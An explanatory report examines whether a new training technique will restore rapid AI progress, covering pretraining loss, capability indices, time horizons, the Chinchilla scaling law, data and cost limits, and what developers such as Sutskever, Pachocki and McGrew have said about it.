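# The belief that the next technique will restore rapid AI progress, and the evidence for and against it

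## How AI models are improved and how progress is measured

Many of the people who build AI models expect progress to stay fast even if the technique now driving it starts to yield less, because they expect a different technique, the next method, to take over as the main source of progress. The models are large language models, programs that generate text and computer code one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also run them as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Recent history gives the belief some support. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 as coming from the later stages of training, while the first stage, pretraining, improved little. This is only one example, and it looks different on different measures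 of progress.

### Where developers spend compute

Compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to build or run a model. Developers can use more of it in pretraining, in reinforcement learning, or when the finished model answers a question.

In pretraining, software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model would give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. After trillions of steps, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but makes an unreliable assistant. Developers can use extra compute at this stage to train a larger model, train on more text, or both. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in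 *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that this simple process creates.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the base model. The model attempts a task, often many times, and a grader scores the attempts. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* dates OpenAI's use of RL on automatically graded problems to around 2023 or 2024. This training produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

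Accounts of what RL adds differ slightly. The machine learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and that post-training, which is everything after pretraining, lets the model access it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to behave like helpful and honest assistants. The difference matters for forecasting because, if RL mostly helps models use what they learned in pretraining, gains from RL will run short unless pretraining improves too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is unclear how much gains from RL depend on pretraining. However, they find it plausible that existing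 base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

With test-time compute, a model generates more reasoning before it answers, or makes several attempts and keeps one, while its parameters stay the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that answers some questions quickly and reasons for longer over others, with a "pro" version for extended reasoning. A developer pays for pretraining and RL once per model, but test-time compute costs money on every question. It also works far better after RL has trained the model to use a long chain of reasoning well, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Heavier RL, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning also all arrived over the same few months, as the research group Epoch AI noted in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

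Developers can also improve the algorithms or the data so that a model reaches the same performance with less compute. The factor by which the required compute falls is called the compute efficiency gain. The next technique could therefore be a new use for compute or a way to make an existing use much more efficient.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text that its developer kept out of the training data. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and two models, A and B, are given the first word. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

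| Actual next token | Probability from A | Negative log | Probability from B | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **2.00** | | **1.47** |

The negative natural logarithm is zero when a model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Model B has the lower loss, so it is the better predictor. This average loss is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, which is about 7.4 for A and 4.4 for B. Model A's average uncertainty is therefore equivalent to that of a choice among roughly seven equally likely tokens.

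A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, which is why Pachocki uses the words "compressor" and "predictor" interchangeably. An ideal code uses fewer bits for a token to which the model gave a higher probability. The three words take about 8.6 bits to store with A's probabilities and about 6.4 with B's.

Loss changes smoothly, and developers can forecast it before an expensive training run with a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller runs. It is harder to compare between companies, because it depends on the tokenizer (the software that cuts up the text) and on the test text. If a different tokenizer split "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and model A were certain of "olate" after seeing "choc", A's total loss for the sentence would stay at 5.99. Its average loss would drop from 2.00 to 1.50, because the sentence would have four tokens instead of three, even though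 A had not improved. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) points out that OpenAI's published figures were measured on a held-out sample of its own code. A developer could also distort the measure on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss if the test text contained a single Z.

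### Capability scores and time horizons

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to measuring what users care about. But a single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress, because once models reach the top of it, their scores no longer show which model is better. Epoch AI reports that models typically reach that point within one to three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection into one scale. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, which lets Epoch AI estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's related index for mathematics illustrates the principle. In that index, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(*a*(*θ* −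 *b*)), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). With *a* set to 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time, and a model one unit above it answers correctly 73% of the time.

By convention, the ECI assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The scale has no meaningful zero, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert a score into expected results on each benchmark.

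Single scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, scores 161.7, well inside that range. A trend across a dozen models is much more informative than a gap between two.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses a more tangible unit, the time people need for a task. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then run each model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means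 that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, however long the model itself takes. It does not mean that the model could do half of a programmer's job, since real work has vaguer goals and more context than a test task. Users who need reliability would look at the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

The ECI and the time horizon share a bias towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and RL works most easily. Epoch AI warned in its April study that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. One of the four measures in that study, an index built from the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that recent RL training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had little early data with which to detect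 a change.

### Why loss and capability can part ways

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before RL and without any long chain of reasoning. Whatever the later stages add cannot appear in it. Kaplan illustrated this with three OpenAI models: GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, their pretraining losses are almost identical, but their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI are 127, 142.5 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training, had a lower loss than all three and scored only 137. Kaplan concludes that a given loss puts a floor under a model's capability and no ceiling over it. (The in-house scores draw on Anthropic's internal benchmarks as well,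 as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains, so they do not match Epoch AI's own: o3 has 147 on the public index.)

The two measures are still closely related. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models using only each model's release date and the loss of its base model. Together they accounted for 90% of the variation. Among models with equal loss, later ones scored higher, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. This suggests that roughly half of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) would have continued if pretraining had stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

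So a flat loss curve does not establish that AI progress has stalled, and a rising ECI does not establish that pretraining still pays.

### The level of capability and its rate of change

Everyone in this dispute agrees that models are better than they were two years ago, but they disagree about the rate of improvement. A new method can make models more capable without changing that rate.

Suppose an index stands at 100 and gains 10 points a year. One new method immediately raises it by 15 points, after which it continues to gain 10 a year. Another method brings no immediate gain but doubles the pace to 20 points a year. The first method leads 125 to 120 after one year but trails 145 to 160 after three. The two are level at eighteen months, so anyone who compared their scores before then would have picked the wrong one as the lasting improvement.

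Researchers therefore look for a trend break, a date at which the slope of a measured trend changes. Cotra and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models and found a break in February 2026, after which loss fell faster. In the April study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

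Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the scale. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which multiplies them by about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the seven-month trend is a straight line, showing steady progress. On a linear scale in hours, the same trend curves upwards ever more steeply. A claim that progress is "slowing" or "speeding up" therefore means little without the measure and the scale.

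### Three claims inside one belief

The belief in a next method joins three claims that call for different evidence.

1. **Returns to the current method are falling.** Diminishing returns means that each further equal multiple of compute or data brings a smaller gain than the last. A wall would mean no further gain. Neither is the same as rising cost. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports "log-linear" gains from RL, a pattern in which each doubling of effort adds about the same amount. Every step then costs twice as much as the one before, but the return to a doubling has not fallen.
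2. **A next method will arrive soon.** This is a claim about a date. To test it, one needs a candidate technique, evidence that it works at the scale of the leading models, and a deadline.
3. **The next method will restore or exceed the earlier rate.** This is a claim about a slope, so a jump in scores at launch does not settle it. The test takes a record of models long enough to tell the two apart, on a measure that the new method affects.

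A developer may be right that returns to the current method are falling and that a new method is close, but wrong to expect sustained rapid progress if the new method brings one jump and little improvement after it. Progress can also stay fast without a new method if returns to the current one hold up.

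## What AI developers say about the next method

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were gaining less from larger pretraining runs than they had hoped. Executives, investors and researchers responded publicly, and several pointed to test-time compute as a new source of progress. Leading developers have since restated the belief that the next technique will restore rapid progress in different forms, most recently in November 2026.

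### Replies to the reports of a wall

"There is no wall," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X. OpenAI had declined to comment on the reports, and the technology newsletter Platformer, in *AI companies hit a scaling wall* (2024), interpreted the post as denying what they implied rather than their details. Altman may have meant that pretraining was still producing gains, or that OpenAI no longer depended on it, since the company had released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, two months earlier. Only the second meaning would express a belief in a next method, and the post is too short to show which he intended.

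Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, had given a more concrete reason for optimism at a conference in October. He said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a single game with fixed rules, so we can't infer much from this about how much extra thinking would help a language model.

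In his *Ignite Keynote* on 19 November 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the long-running pattern of growth in the power of computer chips. He said both are observations that have held for a time and "not physical laws". He welcomed the doubts about scaling because he expected them to push researchers towards new model architectures, data and computer systems. He also said "a new scaling law" was emerging for test-time compute, and gave o1 as the example.

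Nadella (2025) said in Bangalore in January 2025 that the scaling laws for pretraining would continue to work but were getting harder to follow as datasets, parameter counts and engineering problems grew. He expected test-time compute to be a second source of progress. In the November speech, he had said that performance was doubling about every six months, but he did not specify a measure.

Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put it more strongly in an interview with TechCrunch that month, describing test-time scaling as the second era of scaling laws. This description suggests that one method was succeeding another.

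Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of an early paper on scaling laws, saw no need for a method to replace scaling. *Platformer* quotes him as expecting scaling to continue because he had seen it do so many times before. He admitted that this was "nothing but inductive inference" and that nobody had explained in theory why scaling works. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* (2024) reports him as saying that he had seen no evidence of levelling off but that progress "could stop at any time".

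Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start a research company, Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters later that year that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery", with everyone "looking for the next thing".

### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Sutskever gave a fuller account a year later in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He divided recent history into an age of research, roughly from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, roughly from 2020 to 2025. During the age of scaling, he said, companies knew they could get better results by combining more compute and data in a larger model. He argued that the amounts are now so large that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform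 everything, and that pretraining data is finite. He concluded that researchers must go back to trying many different ideas, now with much bigger computers.

Sutskever had changed the dates since the Reuters interview, in which he called the 2010s the age of scaling. His new dates fit the history better, because OpenAI published its paper on scaling laws for language models in 2020. But these ages are still a loose summary of a period in which companies did both research and scaling.

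Sutskever accepted that companies had already moved from scaling pretraining to scaling RL, but he was reluctant to call the latter scaling. He preferred to ask whether developers were using their compute as productively as they could. If someone found a whole new way to train models, he said, it would be ambiguous whether that counted as scaling or as a better use of resources. An observer could therefore describe the same event as the arrival of a next method or as the continuation of an old trend.

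Ilya Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current technology would continue to bring improvements and that progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Many people had taken his interview as an announcement that scaling was over. The Decoder added his clarification to its report on the interview, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), two days after publishing it. Sutskever's main complaint in the interview was that models generalise far worse than people, meaning that they carry over much less of what they learn to new situations. He has ideas about how to fix this but declined to describe them, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely.

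This clarification matters because years of improvement at the old rate would disprove a claim that progress will stall without a new method, but not a claim that something important will be missing. The second claim is hard to test until Sutskever says what a model with the missing ability could do.

### Pachocki's predictions in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted acceleration rather than a recovery from a slowdown. He told reporters that progress over the last few years had been "surprisingly slow". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* (2026), he promised significant improvements in the short term and "extremely significant" ones in the medium term, but gave no dates. The Decoder guessed that he was optimistic because GPT-5.5 could serve as the base for a new generation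 of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had for o1 and o3. If so, the expected gains would come from applying a known method to a better base model.

Pachocki's history may explain why he found the period slow. In his September essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he recalls RLSlow, an OpenAI project that in mid-2023 produced the first results that gave him confidence that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models. He spent that night at the office with a colleague, thinking that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. The public could not use o1 until more than a year later. Because he had reached that conclusion in 2023, he may have been disappointed by a pace that impressed others.

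In his most specific prediction, he wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining "could conceivably" come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He made the prediction on 22 November 2026, in the post that published OpenAI's pretraining losses. Cotra and Denain found that these losses had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

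KIberblick's German report on the post, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), describes how solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single thread on OpenAI's internal chat when the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research and, according to Lorica, expects AI itself to contribute to the discoveries.

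In 2024, Nadella and Midha looked beyond pretraining for new gains, while Pachocki now expects the next burst of progress to come from pretraining, the stage that was supposed to be running out. He gives an earliest date but does not name a technique. His evidence is indirect because it rests on an analogy between proofs and training algorithms, so he is right to hedge the forecast with "conceivably". A proof can be checked soon after a model writes it, but a new training algorithm has to be tested in training runs, and the most convincing runs are large and expensive.

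### Needed, helpful or already found

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, most directly challenges the idea that AI needs another breakthrough. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025), he names three fundamental concepts for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They are transformers (the neural network design behind language models), scaled-up pretraining, and reasoning. Models would also handle more kinds of input, such as images. He expects to look back from 2035 and see no new fundamental idea beyond these.

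McGrew bases this on his experience at OpenAI. After the company trained GPT-3 in 2020, he says, its researchers could already foresee most of the later steps. They planned to scale up pretraining, add other kinds of input until a model could operate a computer, and experiment with test-time compute. OpenAI began serious work on reasoning in 2021. Each step took years of difficult work, but none surprised the researchers involved.

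McGrew said that pretraining had reached diminishing returns because each further increment of intelligence takes an exponential increase in compute. (He was describing a rise in the compute needed per step, which is not what this report means by diminishing returns.) Reasoning was improving quickly in 2025 because it was new and had plenty of easy improvements left. One of these was to let the model use tools while it reasoned, which OpenAI had wanted from the start but needed six months to build. McGrew expected the easy improvements to run out and progress on reasoning to slow too.

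The speakers therefore disagree about different things, as the table shows. It leaves out Altman and Midha, whose statements were too brief to classify.

| Speaker | Returns to the methods in use | Is a new method needed? | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella, 2024–25 | Pretraining still works but gets harder | Helpful, as an addition to pretraining | Continues quickly |
| Amodei, 2024 | No sign of levelling off | No need stated | Probably continues, but could stop |
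| McGrew, 2025 | Diminishing in pretraining, later in reasoning too | No new fundamental concept | Continues to feel fast, though reasoning slows |
| Sutskever, 2025 | Further gains, but no transformation | Yes, for something important | Does not stall |
| Pachocki, 2026 | Pretraining improving quickly | No need stated, but new pretraining advances may come | Speeds up |

None of the five clearly holds all three parts of the belief: that returns are falling, that a new method will arrive soon, and that it will restore the earlier rate of progress. Sutskever comes closest on the first two parts, but he does not expect progress to stall in the meantime, so the new method would not need to restore the earlier rate. Pachocki expects fast progress without a slowdown first. The full belief is easier to find by combining several people's statements than in any one person's.

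McGrew and Sutskever may also disagree more in wording than in substance. If Sutskever's company found a training method that made models generalise as well as people do, Sutskever would call it the product of a new age of research, while McGrew could call it a refinement of pretraining or reasoning. Unlike most of the other forecasts, McGrew's has a date, but whether it is judged correct will depend on what people agree to call fundamental.

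### How many researchers think scaling is enough

Surveys are a better guide to how widespread a view is than statements by a few famous people. The best-known survey is in a March 2025 report by the presidential panel on the future of AI research at the AAAI, a scientific society for the field. The panel asked researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

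That is a large majority for the view that something new is needed, but only to reach the goal named in the question. Respondents could have given that answer because they expected progress to stop soon, or while expecting ten years of very fast progress that ends somewhere short of AGI. The panel also did not ask whether a new method was on its way. The result therefore cannot show how many researchers share the developers' optimism.

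The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. Reasoning models were only months old when the panel published its report, so some respondents may have taken the phrase to mean only larger pretraining runs, and others all the techniques then in use. McGrew's position shows why the difference matters. He thinks pretraining by itself has diminishing returns, but he counts reasoning among the breakthroughs already made.

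Most of the respondents worked at universities, so they faced less commercial pressure than company staff but also had less access to unpublished results. McGrew says academic papers often rediscovered what OpenAI had found long before. The survey also predates 2026. In its April report on GPT-5.5, The Decoder wrote that a growing number of researchers saw the language model approach as a dead end and wanted new architectures, but it didn't say how many.

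### What the speakers had to gain

Critics of the industry often suspect that executives predict fast progress because they need money. AI developers do need large sums. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* puts the cost of training the largest models of 2024 at up to $100 million and cites Amodei's estimate that it could reach $100 billion within a few years. A company planning to spend that much would find it hard to tell investors that its methods were failing.

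Most of the optimistic statements came at commercially useful moments:

- Nadella illustrated the new scaling law with Think Harder, a feature of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that ran on o1.
- Midha's firm invests in AI companies. He sat on the board of the French developer Mistral and had personally invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars when Amodei said that scaling would probably continue.
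- Pachocki promised "extremely significant" improvements at a product launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was then facing a growing narrative that it had lost ground to Anthropic among business customers.

Sutskever, the most prominent sceptic of scaling, also had a financial reason for his view. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, but it had less compute than the largest companies and planned no quick product releases. It would have little chance if more compute were enough, but a small group of good researchers could win if the field needed new ideas. Anyone who dismisses Altman's view because of his motives therefore has to dismiss Sutskever's as well. Sutskever also argued that large companies like scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest, whereas nobody can tell in advance what a research budget will produce.

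Several statements deserve more weight because they ran against the speaker's interest. Amodei did not have to say, while his company was raising money, that progress could stop at any time. Sutskever weakened the case for his own company by clarifying that scaling would keep bringing gains. McGrew had already left OpenAI when he spoke of diminishing returns, so he had less reason to protect its sales pitch. He added that he hoped he was wrong about the lack of new ideas because that would be more fun.

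Pachocki's later statements are harder to classify. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day he published *An Alien Mind*, he called for the whole industry to slow down. In November, he acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz agrees that this was a real drawback. The post also proposed common limits, quoted by Larsen and colleagues, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Altman endorsed agreeing on such limits.

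A company that only wanted to attract investment would have little reason to ask for a limit on its own models, though a common limit would also hold back its rivals. Warnings about a technology's power also advertise it. On the day Pachocki called for a slowdown, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Someone arguing for urgent limits also has a reason, apart from money, to stress how soon the next burst could come.

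When a chief executive has a strong incentive to reassure investors, a reassuring statement is much weaker evidence than an admission of trouble. Suppose, using invented figures, that returns to a company's main method are equally likely to be holding up or falling. If they are holding up, the executive says so 95% of the time and says they are falling the other 5%. If they are falling, the executive admits it 20% of the time and otherwise says they are holding up. A reassuring statement then raises the probability that returns are holding up from 50% to only 54%, while an admission raises the probability that they are falling from 50% to 80%.

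A self-interested reassurance is therefore weak evidence for its claim, but arguments from motive often wrongly treat it as evidence against the claim. Judging a claim by the speaker's motive also ignores what the speaker knows. When Altman denied that there was a wall, he had strong commercial reasons to do so, but his company had also been working for more than a year on a method that its researchers believed would scale. A *Platformer* reporter made a similar allowance for Anthropic in 2024. The reporter thought that many people there were worried enough about rapid progress to be relieved by a slowdown, and that they would say so if they saw one.

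## Why returns to a single method fall

The claim that pretraining brings diminishing returns follows from a formula that researchers have fitted to hundreds of training runs, so it doesn't have to rest on what developers say. In this formula, loss keeps falling as developers multiply compute and data, but each multiplication lowers it by less than the one before.

### The scaling law

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used the results to design a larger model called Chinchilla. Their formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, is:

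*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

- *L* is the pretraining loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss that comes from limited data.

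The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Researchers estimate the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* from training runs.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of the points in one of the original paper's charts. When they refitted the formula, they found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and produced inaccurate constants. Their estimates are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658.

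Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute *C* is roughly 6*ND*. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. The balance is best when moving a little compute between model size and training text no longer helps, which happens when *αA*/*N*^*α* = *βB*/*D*^*β*.

This condition keeps the two reducible terms in a fixed ratio, so a developer who wants to halve the reducible loss has to halve both. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/*α*), or 7.3, times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/*β*), or 6.7, times as many tokens. Compute depends on the product of the two, so it must grow about 49-fold. The same reasoning for any reduction gives the general rule:

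reducible loss ∝ *C*^−*αβ*/(*α*+*β*)

With these constants the exponent is 0.178, and tenfold compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%.

### What each tenfold increase buys

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. The table starts from those values and increases parameters and tokens in the same proportion.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold |
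|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 10 | 228 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 742 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 trillion | 125 trillion | 0.030 | 1.848 | 0.015 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining gap between the loss and *E*, so each lowers the loss by less than the one before. The first lowers it by 0.053. Lowering it by another 0.053 would take 53 times as much compute, rather than ten times, and a third reduction of that size is impossible because it would take the loss below *E*.

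A developer could aim for steady percentage cuts in the reducible loss instead. Halving it every two years would require multiplying compute by about seven every year, indefinitely. If compute grew by a fixed amount rather than a fixed multiple, progress would soon become very slow. For example, going from 10 units of compute to 11 cuts the reducible loss by only 1.7%.

These figures are less precise than they look, because all the rows describe models larger than any used to fit the formula. The standard error of *E* is also 0.03, as large as the reducible loss in the last row. With the original paper's constants, halving the reducible loss would take about 88 times as much compute, rather than 49.

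The advice to grow models and datasets together has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it after changing the original analysis in several ways. But the Chinchilla formula does not always forecast well. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with another formula that couples the effects of model size and data. When researchers fitted both to an L-shaped selection of training runs and predicted much larger ones, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times the other's. With the full set of runs, the two did about equally well.

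### What could stop inputs from growing

Human-written text has the clearest limit. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This counts only text good enough for training and allows for models to train on the same text more than once. The paper projected that developers would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. They could reach that point sooner if they trained small models on far more text than they would under the balance described above, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

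New writing will not keep up with the demand for training data. In April 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported an estimate by Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, that online data was growing by about 7% a year while training data was tripling annually. At those rates, a developer already using a tenth of the stock would need all of it in a little over two years. Synthetic text generated by models is one possible substitute, but *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had found it disappointing for pretraining.

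Based roughly on the scaling law, a balanced model would need 300 trillion tokens at about 60,000 times Chinchilla's compute. By then it would have removed about 86% of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Beyond that point only a larger model could help, and the loss would level off near 1.83. The shortage would therefore eventually stop progress from human text, but only after most of the possible gain. The timing is very uncertain, partly because Besiroglu and colleagues' fit allows the best balance for the largest runs to be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

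Money could run out first. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, the upper figure reported for 2024, and the price of compute stays the same. Halving the reducible loss would then cost about $4.9 billion, and halving it again about $240 billion. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI asking in October 2024 whether developers would really train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and saying that "at some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down." Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms make each halving cost less than in this example.

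Using a larger budget also requires working data centres, which need chips and electricity. The Obsolete Newsletter argued that combining very large models with long reasoning would increase the pressure to build chip factories and power plants. It mentioned Microsoft's deal to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but noted that compute was already scarce, so such deals did not show that returns were falling.

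None of these limits had stopped growth by August 2026. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used in the largest training run to date, which were still rising exponentially that month. Estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain, and the chart cannot show how much longer budgets and power supplies will allow the trend to continue.

### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

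The main reply to the flattening argument is that users want models to complete whole tasks, not predict single tokens. Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that a small improvement at each step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the model completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. This probability is one half when *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

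| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its test score, but makes the longest task it can complete ten times longer. When accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. The time horizon can therefore grow exponentially while scores on short tests barely change.

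However, this does not cancel the diminishing returns in the scaling law. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss. Tenfold compute would then let a model complete tasks only about 1.5 times longer, and doubling task length would take 49 times as much compute. To sustain METR's original seven-month doubling through pretraining alone, a developer would have to increase compute 49-fold every seven months, which nobody could afford for long. If task length keeps doubling at that pace, either errors are falling much faster than the reducible loss or other methods are producing much of the improvement.

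Another estimate of how compute translates into ability is more hopeful. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, raises a model's ability by slightly more than one standard deviation among people in a profession. The estimate comes partly from comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams, and Redwood Research calls it speculative, with huge error bars. In a profession of two million people, one standard deviation is the gap between the median and roughly the 300,000th best person, and also the gap between the 2,700th best and the 63rd. If the estimate is right, each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, and that amount could be worth much more near the top.

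Sinha and colleagues tested their argument with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave seven open models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total without reasoning before it answered.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its attempts beyond 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and testing only the first step would have missed nearly all of this difference. The benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although the researchers had at most four sizes from any one family.

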